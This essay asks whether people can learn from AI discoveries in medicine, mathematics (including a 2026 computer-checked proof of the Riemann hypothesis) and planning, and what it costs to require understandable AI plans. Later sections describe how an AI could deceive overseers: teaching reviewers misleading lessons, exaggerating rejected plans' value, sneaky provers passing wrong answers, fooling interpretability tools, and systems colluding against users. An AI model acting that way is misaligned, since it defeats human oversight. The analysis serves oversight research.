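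With so few people, the plausible range is 0.56 to 0.95 for the first figure and 0.29 to 0.79 for the second. The ranges overlap so much that fragment length may not be the better marker. On a web page, Goodfire calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering this kind of model, a much stronger claim than the evidence in its own report supports.

Nobody has reported training doctors to use the marker or confirming it in a larger group, though Goodfire wrote that larger tests were under way. Doctors wouldn't learn to recognize the marker by eye, as pathologists do with TAF, because it is a score calculated from DNA that a laboratory has to sequence. So far, people have learned only which measurement to investigate next.

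### Is the feature in the patient or the scanner?

The main danger in learning from a medical model is that its predictions may depend on how the data were collected. Suppose a cancer hospital sees the sickest patients and uses a scanner that makes slides slightly bluer. A model trained on slides from several hospitals could then predict death from the blue tint, and pathologists who learned to see the tint would learn nothing about the disease. A model can also pick up differences in the mix of patients, such as their ages or other illnesses.

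In the colon cancer study, pathologists named the ten groups of patches that best explained the model's scores. They described one group as "out of focus regions". These patches were linked to lower risk scores in the first set of patients, but the link was not statistically significant in the second. If nobody had looked at the patches, the researchers might have mistaken a focusing problem for a sign of a milder tumour.

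Every slide in that study came from one Austrian hospital and was scanned with the same model of scanner. This kept the network from relying on differences between scanners, but the study couldn't show that TAF would work elsewhere. The Italian study was a much better test, because the patients came from another country and the pathologists used glass slides, with no scanner involved. The pathologists also didn't know which patients had died, so they couldn't have unconsciously found more TAF in those patients.

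Delavari and colleagues removed photographs of diseased eyes because some diseases may be more common in one sex. They flipped the images of right eyes to match left ones, and checked that the men and women in the last two sets were of similar age. However, all 500 photographs in those sets came from one Vancouver hospital, and the records didn't include ethnicity. Some of the 367 patients contributed more than one photograph, but the statistical tests treated every photograph as independent. Two of the five differences were barely statistically significant and may not replicate.

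*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* shows that a model's accuracy can vary considerably between clinics and patients. Its model identified sex correctly in 86.5 per cent of photographs from the collection that supplied its training data, but in 78.6 per cent of those from an outside clinic. Accuracy fell to 69.4 per cent when the centre of the retina was diseased.

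Goodfire's marker is the most exposed to this problem. The length of DNA fragments in a blood sample can depend on how staff handle the sample, such as how long it stands before processing. The researchers trained the classifier on people of similar age and sex, ranked the measurements within each person to reduce differences between batches, and tested the classifier on a separate group. They still warn that fragment length may predict the disease only because it is correlated with something else.

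### How close did people come to the models?

Nobody ran the colon cancer model on the Italian slides, so we can only compare it roughly with the pathologists. After four years, 13 of the 30 patients who had died of the cancer had widespread TAF, as did 29 of the 164 patients still alive and under observation. Treating widespread TAF as a yes-or-no prediction gives an AUC of

(1 + 13/30 − 29/164) / 2 = 0.63

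The model scored about 0.70 in Austria, and a computer's measurement of TAF alone scored 0.66 and 0.68. But because there were only 30 deaths, the pathologists' true score could plausibly be from about 0.53 to 0.72, so they may have done as well as the model or far worse.

The retina study allows a closer comparison between people and the network. The network's AUC is the chance that it gives a random male eye a more "male" score than a random female eye, and participants likewise had to tell the male eye from the female one in each pair. The AUC was 0.66 on one set of photographs and 0.73 on another, so the participants' 66 per cent accuracy was about as good as the network's weaker result. Delavari and colleagues take this as a sign that people may have learned everything there was to learn from the network.

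But this network was a fairly poor one to learn from, because it had trained on only 3,306 photographs. The best published model trained on nearly 1.8 million and reached an AUC of 0.97. People beat guessing by only about a third as much as that model did. The better model must use information that the five differences leave out, and nobody appears to have tried to teach that information to doctors.

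## What have mathematicians learned from results found by machines?

Mathematicians have learned most when a machine found a pattern and people then explained it. They are only starting to absorb the proofs that AI produced in 2026. Unlike a model's medical diagnosis, a mathematical proof can be checked completely by a computer, so people can be sure that a result is true before anyone understands why.

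### How a computer checks a proof

The sum of two even numbers is even because the numbers can be written as 2m and 2n, and 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). A formal proof spells out every step of an argument like this in a precise language such as Lean. A small program called a kernel then accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel checks a proof with millions of lines the same way it checks a short one, and nobody has to understand the argument.

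People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. For the Riemann hypothesis, they had done this in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how mathematicians added the statement to Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

Kernels can also have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike in kernel bugs in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. The usual precaution is to run several independently written kernels on the same proof. Breitner went further and built a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

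### A link between two kinds of knot invariant

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same however someone bends the loop. Some invariants, such as volume, describe the geometry of the space around the knot. Others come from algebra, including the signature, which is a whole number.

In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. The network did far better than chance, so the two had to be related. The researchers then measured how much each input affected the prediction and found that three mattered most. The mathematicians on the team combined these three into a new quantity, the slope, and guessed that it was about twice the signature. They expected the slope and twice the signature to differ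 by no more than a fixed multiple of the knot's volume plus a constant.

This held for large collections of knots, but the mathematicians then constructed knots that broke it. They eventually proved a corrected version:

|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³

Here σ is the signature, c is a constant and r measures how narrow the space around the knot gets. Halving r makes the permitted gap eight times larger, which allows for the awkward knots.

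The machine supplied a short list of quantities to look at and evidence that a relationship existed. People chose the inputs, wrote the formula, found that it was wrong, corrected it and proved it. Davis (2021) argued in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* that ordinary statistics would probably have been enough to find the pattern, which may be right, although nobody had found it that way.

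### Murmurations of elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − x. For each prime number p, mathematicians count its solutions in arithmetic that keeps only remainders after division by p, and record

a(p) = p − number of solutions

This curve has seven solutions for p = 5, so a(5) is −2. Each curve also has a rank, which is roughly the number of independent solutions in fractions that generate infinitely many others.

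Machine-learning programs predicted the rank well from a list of these numbers. While investigating why, He, Lee and colleagues (*Murmurations of Elliptic Curves*, 2022) averaged a(p) over thousands of curves with the same rank and similar complexity, then plotted the averages against p. They expected noise but saw waves, which reminded them of a flock of starlings.

The programs' success gave people a reason to look, but a person had to think of making the plot, which needed only averages. People also had to explain the waves. In 2023 Nina Zubrilina proved a formula for them for modular forms, a much larger family of objects, some of which correspond to elliptic curves. In 2025 Will Sawin and Andrew Sutherland conjectured a formula for elliptic curves themselves.

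### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2026 machines began to supply the proofs as well. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function. This starts out as

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians extend it to complex values of s. The hypothesis is that whenever ζ(s) is zero, the real part of s is exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. This limits how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected spread.

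On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, likely more than people have ever written (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The version in ordinary mathematical prose has about 60,000 pages (Landymore 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), which would take more than eight years to read at 20 pages a day. One independent kernel checked the entire proof in about 28 minutes (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof.

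An online reading guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), splits the argument into 14 components. At its centre is a sum over the whole numbers n up to y:

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. The last two terms cancel the sum's expected size, so G measures how far the primes stray. A zero of ζ with real part b makes G swing up and down by an amount that grows like y to the power b. At y = 10¹⁰⁰, a zero at 0.6 would cause swings roughly ten billion times larger than a zero at 0.5. The proof then has three steps:

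1. Certain combinations of sums like G never rise much above √y on some very long stretches of numbers.
2. A zero to the right of 1/2 would eventually push them higher than that, so no such zero exists.
3. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of 1/2, so there are none to the left either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step. Alpöge traces this step to an argument by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, in an announcement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A polynomial of degree 100 can be zero at no more than 100 points. If each zero is repeated ten times, the polynomial can be zero at no more than ten points. Stepanov used repeated zeros in this way to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in a different number system.

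Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge and Claude imitated a repeated zero with theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested chaining √X lifts to handle a sum over numbers up to X, so a sum over numbers up to a trillion would need a million lifts.

### Have people learned the ideas?

At first, experts couldn't make sense of the sketch in the announcement, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 24 November. One expert wrote that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization".

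Within two weeks there were signs of progress. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), which appeared a day later, gives a short derivation that builds on a simplification by Sernau and an exposition by Rubinstein. It requires controlling a sum over primes only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on.

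But Holtz doesn't derive the remaining arithmetic bound, as the abstract emphasizes. So people have started by learning the part that turns a bound on primes into a statement about zeros, which the reading guide already described as well understood. The new and difficult part, which uses theta lifts, still exists mostly as Lean code.

The best evidence that someone learned an idea from a machine is what Alpöge did before he had a proof. If a concept is something a learner can use on new cases, he seems to have picked one up from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. By his account, he recognised in it a version of Stepanov's argument without the repeated zeros. He then looked for a way to add them, and he and Claude had the full proof by 16 November. Quanta Magazine notes that, unlike other recent AI results, this one seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. But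 Alpöge says that Claude far outpaced him near the end, so the proof doesn't show what he could have done with the idea alone.

People can absorb a machine's result much faster when it arrives as a normal paper. In August, Claude (2026) proved that over two thirds of the zeta function's zeros covered by the Riemann hypothesis have real part 1/2 and are also simple, meaning not repeated. The paper is about 34 pages long, with numerical illustrations and an appendix on how the discovery came about. Two Anthropic mathematicians studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it. Youness Lamzouri explained a Claude result, evidently this one, to a general mathematical audience in Bonn three weeks after it was announced. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since shown that all of these zeros have real part 1/2, but it doesn't settle whether they are all simple.

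### Is there a new idea to learn?

In March 2026 Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said that the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* maps the fields that Claude's proof draws on. According to Zador, mathematicians have so far found only existing kinds of mathematics in the proof. He compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search that Deep Blue used to beat Kasparov.

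If that comparison is right, the proof may contain little for people to learn, just as some engine moves may work only because hundreds of lines of play happen to turn out well. But Zador says he is not a mathematician, and he generated the map automatically. Readers also can't tell from a map of fields whether the proof is an aimless tour of number theory or makes the kind of connection Tao had in mind. Using theta lifts to imitate repeated zeros sounds more like a connection. For now, the safest view seems to be Williams's, that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

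### Will understanding keep up?

Alpöge predicts that others will massively simplify the argument, "likely immediately", and he plans to study it and write it up properly himself. According to Landymore, he also said of the 60,000 pages, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that explains the new ideas, and such work will probably appear because the problem is so famous.

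Less famous results may have to wait much longer for an explanation. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. If each took a mathematician three weeks to explain, one person would need about 41 years to explain them all. There are more than enough mathematicians to share the work, but only a few specialists may be able to explain each result, and they may prefer to prove something new. Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that producing mathematics may stop being a significant bottleneck. Landymore reports that many mathematicians doubt the value of AI proofs that nobody fully understands.

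Johannes Schmitt, who helped write a declaration on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed, told Quanta Magazine about long, technical manuscripts that had the typical signs of bad AI writing and came from authors working far from their own field. Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, asks contributors to disclose how much of a paper they understand. If they answer honestly, their answers could become a useful record of whether people's understanding is falling behind the results they post.

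### A five-page answer

An operator is a rule that transforms vectors in the way a matrix does. If complex numbers are allowed, any matrix larger than one by one maps some line into itself. The invariant subspace problem is whether something similar is true in Hilbert space, where vectors can have infinitely many coordinates. Specifically, it is whether every bounded operator maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself.

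Many operators obviously have a nontrivial closed invariant subspace. For example, the operator that shifts (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) to (0, x₁, x₂, …) sends every vector that begins with 0 to another vector that begins with 0. But on 2 December Anthropic posted a paper in which Claude constructs an operator and proves that it has no such subspace. The proof is only five pages long, according to Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026). Go Check Yourself ran the Lean version through three kernels and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert space (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). Mathematicians had known for decades that some operators on Banach spaces, which are more general, have no such subspace.

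A superhuman result therefore doesn't have to be hard to follow. People had failed for decades to find an argument that a specialist can read in a day. Much the same happened on a small scale in Muggleton and colleagues' experiment, where people could apply a rule they had failed to find.

This is a favourable case, though, because Claude needed only one operator to answer the question with a no, whereas a yes would have required an argument covering all of them. Anthropic's researchers also improved the presentation, so some of its clarity is due to them. A reader could check all five pages without learning how to construct the next counterexample, and nobody has had time to find out whether specialists can construct one.

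Later proofs of a result may be shorter than the first, and people write long arguments too. Alessandro Maria Masullo's separate attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, runs to 940 pages, and he says it is far from ready. But some proofs are hard to shorten. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, by checking well over a thousand cases. Two decades later, other mathematicians had simplified the proof, but they still needed a computer to check 633 cases.

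## Can teaching people lower the cost of requiring understandable plans?

Teaching people can reduce the drawbacks of a legibility requirement, the rule that people may use an AI's plan only if they understand it. The drawbacks may still grow if machines improve faster than people learn. Mathematicians can accept a proof that nobody understands because a computer can check every step. The main argument for the rule is that no computer can check a plan for a power grid or a drug trial so completely.

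### What the rule costs

Let P be the set of plans that an AI can produce, U the set of plans that reviewers understand, and V(p) the value of plan p. The legibility cost is

C = max V(p) over P − max V(p) over the plans in both P and U

or the value of the best plan minus the value of the best plan that reviewers understand. V is a plan's actual value to people, which may differ from the AI's estimate. If the AI's favourite plan would secretly do harm, its V is low and people lose nothing by rejecting it. The rule exists to catch such plans, so C measures only the price of that protection.

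Restricting the AI to plans that reviewers already understand means accepting the cost. Teaching adds plans to U, but it lowers the cost only if one of the new plans is better than the best plan already in U.

In an invented example, the AI's best plan is worth 100 and the best plan reviewers understand is worth 80. Teaching reviewers raises the 80 to 88, but a newer machine raises the 100 to 115, so the gap grows from 20 to 27.

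| | Best plan | Best understood plan | Legibility cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Teaching, old machine | 100 | 88 | 12 |
| No teaching, new machine | 115 | 80 | 35 |
| Teaching, new machine | 115 | 88 | 27 |

The cost grows from 20 to 27 even though the teaching worked. Without the teaching, it would have grown to 35, so the teaching lowered the cost by 8 per decision. To keep the cost at 20, the teaching would have had to lower it by 15, nearly twice as much.

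### When does a lesson pay?

Suppose that finding a concept and preparing the lesson costs F, teaching each of m reviewers costs t, and the concept adds g to each of n later decisions. Teaching pays if

n × g > F + m × t

If F is 60, t is 4 and there are ten reviewers (all invented figures), the total is 100. If the concept gains 8 per decision, reviewers have to use it 13 times before the gains exceed that total. A concept that helps with only one plan would have to gain more than 100 on that plan to be worth teaching.

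Faster machines can shorten a lesson's useful life. If a newer machine finds a plan worth 86 that reviewers understand without the lesson, the gain falls from 8 to 2. Suppose that reviewers use the concept r times a year and that the gain shrinks by a fraction d each year. The total gain is then

r × g × (1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + …) = r × g / d

With five uses a year, a gain that shrinks by 20 per cent a year adds up to 200, twice the price of the lesson. If the gain shrinks by half each year, it adds up to 80 and the lesson loses money. But faster machines can make a lesson more valuable if their new plans build on the concept that reviewers have learned.

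### A robot that can explain itself or do what people expect

Robotics researchers studied a similar choice years ago. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, considered a robot searching a damaged building while a supervisor follows its progress on an outdated map. The robot can take the best route and explain what has changed, or take a worse route that makes more sense to the supervisor. Their program chooses the plan and explanation that minimise

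length of explanation + α × extra cost of the plan

where α sets how much a worse plan matters compared with a longer explanation. In one case the robot could use a passage that had opened when walls collapsed, which meant explaining three changes to the map. Or it could clear rubble from a corridor and explain only one.

In an experiment with 27 people, the plans they would have expected cost 16 on average. Plans that needed one correction to the map cost 8.5, and the robot's best plans, which needed 2.5 corrections on average, cost 5.5. The first correction saved 7.5, and the remaining 1.5 saved another 3. The averages come from different maps, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a little teaching can remove much of the cost.

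This was unusually easy to teach, because people only had to learn whether a path was open or blocked. The program also overestimated people by assuming that they could plan as well as the robot once they had the right map. Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the robot's plan was the best one on their own map.

### Microscope AI

Some safety proposals would have people do more of the planning themselves. In microscope AI, researchers train a model to make predictions, study what it has learned and use that knowledge to decide what to do. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes the idea, which comes from Olah, an interpretability researcher. For example, a microscope for Google Translate would let users see everything the program has learned about language, not just its translations.

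The search for AlphaZero's concepts was a small experiment in this direction. People who use an AI as a microscope make their own plans, so they meet the requirement that plans be understandable. But they still get worse results if an AI acting directly would have done better. They also have to learn what the AI knows well enough to act on it, which is harder than reviewing a finished plan.

According to Hubinger, Olah agrees that microscopes are unlikely to compete with AI systems that act for themselves, and puts more hope in using the same tools to inspect models for problems. Developers with a large lead might be able to rely on microscopes for a while. Olah has found that stronger image-recognition networks contain clearer concepts than weaker ones. He expects this trend to last until about human level, after which the concepts may stay clear but become alien to people. If he is right,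 teaching people what AI systems have discovered will take more work once the systems pass human level, which is when people have the most to learn from them.

### Separating planners from evaluators

*The Open Agency Model* (Drexler, 2023) proposes dividing the work among many AI systems. Some would generate a variety of plans, others would criticise them, and people would choose a plan with the critics' help. Other systems would then carry it out in small steps, with independent monitoring so that people can revise the plan along the way.

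A footnote says that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection", which amounts to a mild requirement that plans be understandable. Having many plans to choose from could reduce the value lost to this requirement, even without teaching. For example, if the best plan is worth 100 but nobody understands it, another system might offer one worth 95 that uses only familiar ideas.

A commenter on Drexler's post objected that choosing among finished plans gives people little control over their contents. Choosing one plan from about four billion conveys only 32 bits of information, while a written plan contains many thousands. The commenter suggested asking people to compare plans repeatedly as the AI revises them. Teaching would help with this too, since a reviewer who understands a plan can say which part to change.

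Another commenter pointed out that a clear written plan doesn't reveal whether the system that wrote it has other aims, and wanted researchers to examine the network as well. Dividing the work between systems makes hidden aims harder to act on, but the systems could still work together against their users.

### Training an AI to write checkable answers

The main alternative to teaching people is training the AI to write answers that people can check with the knowledge they already have. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems. They trained a large language model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier, in repeated rounds:

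1. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct, using examples from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. The new solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so it learns to catch the latest tricks.

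They also trained a prover solely to get the right answer. Its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, and people given 45 seconds per solution got worse at judging them. When the helpful prover was trained for checkability, people became faster and more accurate at judging its solutions, although the only reader during training was another AI.

The prover trained for checkability solved fewer problems, a loss that the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports an accuracy of 60 per cent for this prover and 80 per cent for the comparison prover. The 20-point difference is the legibility cost, measured in accuracy.

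The relative size of the models also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable when it had a ten-thousandth. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poor training settings as the cause, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the prover's work at all. People may likewise be unable to check the work of a sufficiently advanced AI.

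They suggested letting one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for the reader. Kim and Lee tested this with small language models. The solver got 57.0 per cent of the problems right, and the rewritten solutions scored 56.9 per cent. A model trained to solve and explain at once, much as in the older method, scored 22.3 per cent. The researchers note that this model could not reason before writing its explanation, which may account for part of the gap.

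These results suggest that most of the loss is avoidable when a simple explanation exists. But nobody tested whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. The rewriting model also had to keep the solver's answer, so about 43 per cent of its solutions were still wrong, and readers would have to catch the errors.

Like teaching, rewriting adds plans to U, but it doesn't change what reviewers know. It should work well for school maths, where any correct solution can use steps that an adult already accepts. It may do much less for AlphaZero's queen sacrifice, because the reason the sacrifice works is unfamiliar.

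### Checking without understanding

A weaker rule would let people use a plan that they can check but don't understand. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) give the example of a conference organiser who picks a schedule's requirements at random and checks them against fixed records. If a share s of the requirements fail, the chance that n random checks miss every failure is

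(1 − s)ⁿ

If a fifth of the requirements fail, 14 random checks bring the chance of missing every failure below 5 per cent. If only one in 100 fails, that takes 299 random checks, so the organiser would do better to check the whole list.

People also make mistakes while checking. If the organiser gets each check right 98 per cent of the time, and any mistake leads to rejection, a perfect schedule passes 14 checks only about 75 per cent of the time. Adding checks catches more bad plans but also rejects more good ones. Zhang and colleagues worked out conditions under which a series of small checks keeps both kinds of error low, but tested this only with language models in both roles. Answers that passed without revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others.

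This works for requirements that somebody has thought to list. A plan could pass every check and still do harm that nobody anticipated, so people would need to understand the plan to notice the harm.

### How much could teaching save?

Go provides the best estimate of how much expertise can grow. Once professionals could study with strong engines, the gap in quality between their opening moves and the engine's choices shrank by about 31 per cent. If we treat the engine's move as the best plan and the professional's move as the best plan people can understand, learning removed nearly a third of the loss in quality from requiring understandable plans. But this calculation overstates the original loss, because players may well understand a good move that they would never have found. It also compares players with one fixed engine, while the best engines kept improving.

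People can reuse some concepts far more often than others. Go players can use an opening idea in game after game. Pathologists could look for tumour cells next to fat in every patient with colon cancer, so even a small improvement might justify the training. A plan to build an unusual factory may depend on a concept that nobody needs again.

The time needed to teach people varies just as much. Volunteers took about 15 minutes to learn differences between male and female retinas. The estimates from chess suggest that an expert would need 33 to 200 hours to learn a concept made up of 1,000 new patterns. Teaching it to ten reviewers would take 330 to 2,000 hours in total, even if somebody else had already found the concept and written the lesson. Finding a concept also takes a lot of work, since fewer than two in 100 of AlphaZero's candidate concepts passed both filters.

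Chess engines have pulled further ahead of people over the past decade. Perfect play limits how far a game engine can improve, and Go programs may already be close to that limit. Few real-world plans have a known limit like this, so teaching would probably reduce what is lost at any given time by requiring understandable plans, without stopping that loss from growing.

### Where games mislead

Games make teaching look easier than it would be elsewhere. A chess player can find out within hours whether a new idea wins, but people may argue for decades about whether an economic plan worked. The rules of chess also don't change, so a good lesson from 2017 still holds today. A concept about financial markets might stop working once traders learn it.

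Professional players also study full time and have unusually strong reasons to learn. A reviewer with many plans to approve on a deadline will study much less, and may be tempted to call a plan understandable because it looks familiar.

In other ways, games make the problem look harder. Players have to find a good move alone and under time pressure, while a reviewer is given the plan and can ask questions about it. Zhang and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are better at judging other people's arguments than their own. So reviewers might be able to approve many plans they couldn't have produced. Drexler thinks single AI agents are fine for fast tasks like board games, and designed open agencies for slower projects such as developing a drug. Nobody appears to have measured how much teaching helps reviewers judge plans for such projects.

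### What if the AI is the teacher?

An AI seeking approval for a harmful plan could teach reviewers something false or only part of the truth. For example, a chess student who learned that a queen sacrifice can work, but not that it fails when the pawn is on h7, would approve a losing move even though everything in the lesson was true.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Alignment Research Center, 2021) examines a related problem by imagining an AI that guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. The AI might let a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake, and people could miss this if the trick relied on physics they didn't know. One proposed solution is to have other AI systems help people do science until they understand as much as the first AI does.

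The report objects that the helpers may themselves be untrustworthy. Even if they are honest, training an AI that can teach people everything the guard knows may take far more computing power than training the guard. For example, a model that explains why a protein folds in a certain way could require much more computation than one that only predicts its shape. The most accurate model of the world might also have no part that corresponds to "diamond", which would make its knowledge very hard to translate. The researchers were deliberately looking for the worst case, so they claim only that these problems could occur.

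People may have an advantage that this comparison leaves out, because they can study a finished model without having to rediscover everything in it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests that the right interpretation might "click into place". Mathematicians, similarly, could quickly follow Claude's five-page proof. But the paper finds the hope that this will happen unsatisfying, because it can't describe how people would know that an interpretation was correct.

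The best protection against a dishonest teacher is to test each concept on results that the teacher doesn't control. When the Italian pathologists learned to score tumour cells next to fat, the researchers checked their scores against which patients had died. A made-up feature would almost certainly have failed that test. Reviewers could also get lessons from several independent systems, or from researchers who study the model's internals. These protections are much weaker against a plan whose harm would appear only once, years later. They also depend on the model not having learned to fool the researchers' tools. Olah and colleagues recognised that this could happen if developers train models to look understandable.

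### Can a lesson make reviewers worse?

A concept can be persuasive without being true. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations from language models helped people check facts faster but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers. In the prover-verifier games, people got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes as training went on, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of their study had design flaws. An honest explanation can also do harm if it is too long to remember, as happened in the Island Game.

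We can add this danger to the calculation. If a lesson raises the chance of approving a harmful plan by q, and such a plan would do h worth of damage, the net gain per decision is

g − q × h

In the invented example, g is 8. If a harmful plan would cause a loss of 200, a lesson that makes approval of it just 5 percentage points more likely has a net value of 8 − 10 = −2. Even a free lesson would be worth giving only if it raised the chance of approval by less than 4 points.

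Testing reviewers only on good plans would miss this problem. They should also see plans where the concept seems to apply but doesn't, and an organisation should stop using a lesson if it makes people approve more of those plans. This would catch ordinary overconfidence, but not tricks the test writers haven't thought of.

### Few reviewers are grandmasters

If ideas in other fields are as hard to learn as AlphaZero's seem to be, very few people will be able to review the most advanced plans. Reviewers also may not be specialists in everything a plan involves.

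The medical experiments are more encouraging, because non-experts did about as well as specialists with the retinal photographs and small patches of tumour tissue. Some superhuman knowledge may therefore be easy for ordinary people to use once somebody has found it.

For harder concepts, an organisation could split a plan among reviewers who each know one field, though a plan can be sensible in every part and still fail as a whole. And if only five people understand a plan, everyone else has to trust those five, who may be overworked or have an interest in approving it.

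### What if there is no short explanation?

Some good plans may be too complicated for any lesson. Teaching can't remove the part of the cost that comes from these plans, so it helps to split the cost in two:

C = (best plan − best teachable plan) + (best teachable plan − best understood plan)

Suppose the best plan that people could ever learn to understand is worth 92. Teaching can then remove at most 12 of the original cost of 20, and the other 8 will remain as long as the rule does. If many valuable plans are like the longest tablebase wins, which may have no strategy that a person could remember, teaching will be unable to remove most of the legibility cost.

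Nobody knows how large this part is, and it is easy to overestimate, because a plan can look hopelessly complicated just because nobody has simplified it yet. Less than two weeks after the release of Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people had worked out a short version of one part of it. But the long computer proof of the four-colour theorem shows that people can't count on finding a shorter version.

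### Combining teaching with restriction

An organisation could combine restriction with teaching. It would use only plans that reviewers understand now, and use the plans they reject to decide what to teach next. For each decision, the AI would submit its best plan alongside the best one that reviewers understand. If reviewers kept rejecting better plans because of the same unfamiliar concept, a lesson on it would probably be worth the time it took.

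The weak point is that the AI would estimate what people had lost, and it could exaggerate the value of a rejected plan to get a misleading concept taught. The organisation could check some of these estimates in simulations or small, easily reversed trials, but it couldn't do this for plans that can only be carried out at full scale.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a way for robots to combine teaching with the requirement that plans be understandable. The robot must still choose a plan that is optimal according to the person's understanding of the situation, but it can first update that understanding with an explanation. The harder a plan is to explain, the more that counts against the plan. This would be harder to do with AI plans in general, because nobody can list what a reviewer knows as neatly as the paths on a map.

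It would also make sense to try rewriting the explanation before teaching. Suppose a clearer explanation raises the best understandable plan in the invented example from 80 to 84 with almost no effort. A lesson that then raises it to 88 adds only 4, so reviewers have to use the concept 25 times to make up for the 100 spent on teaching it. Lessons would make most sense for ideas that come up often and that nobody can express in familiar terms.
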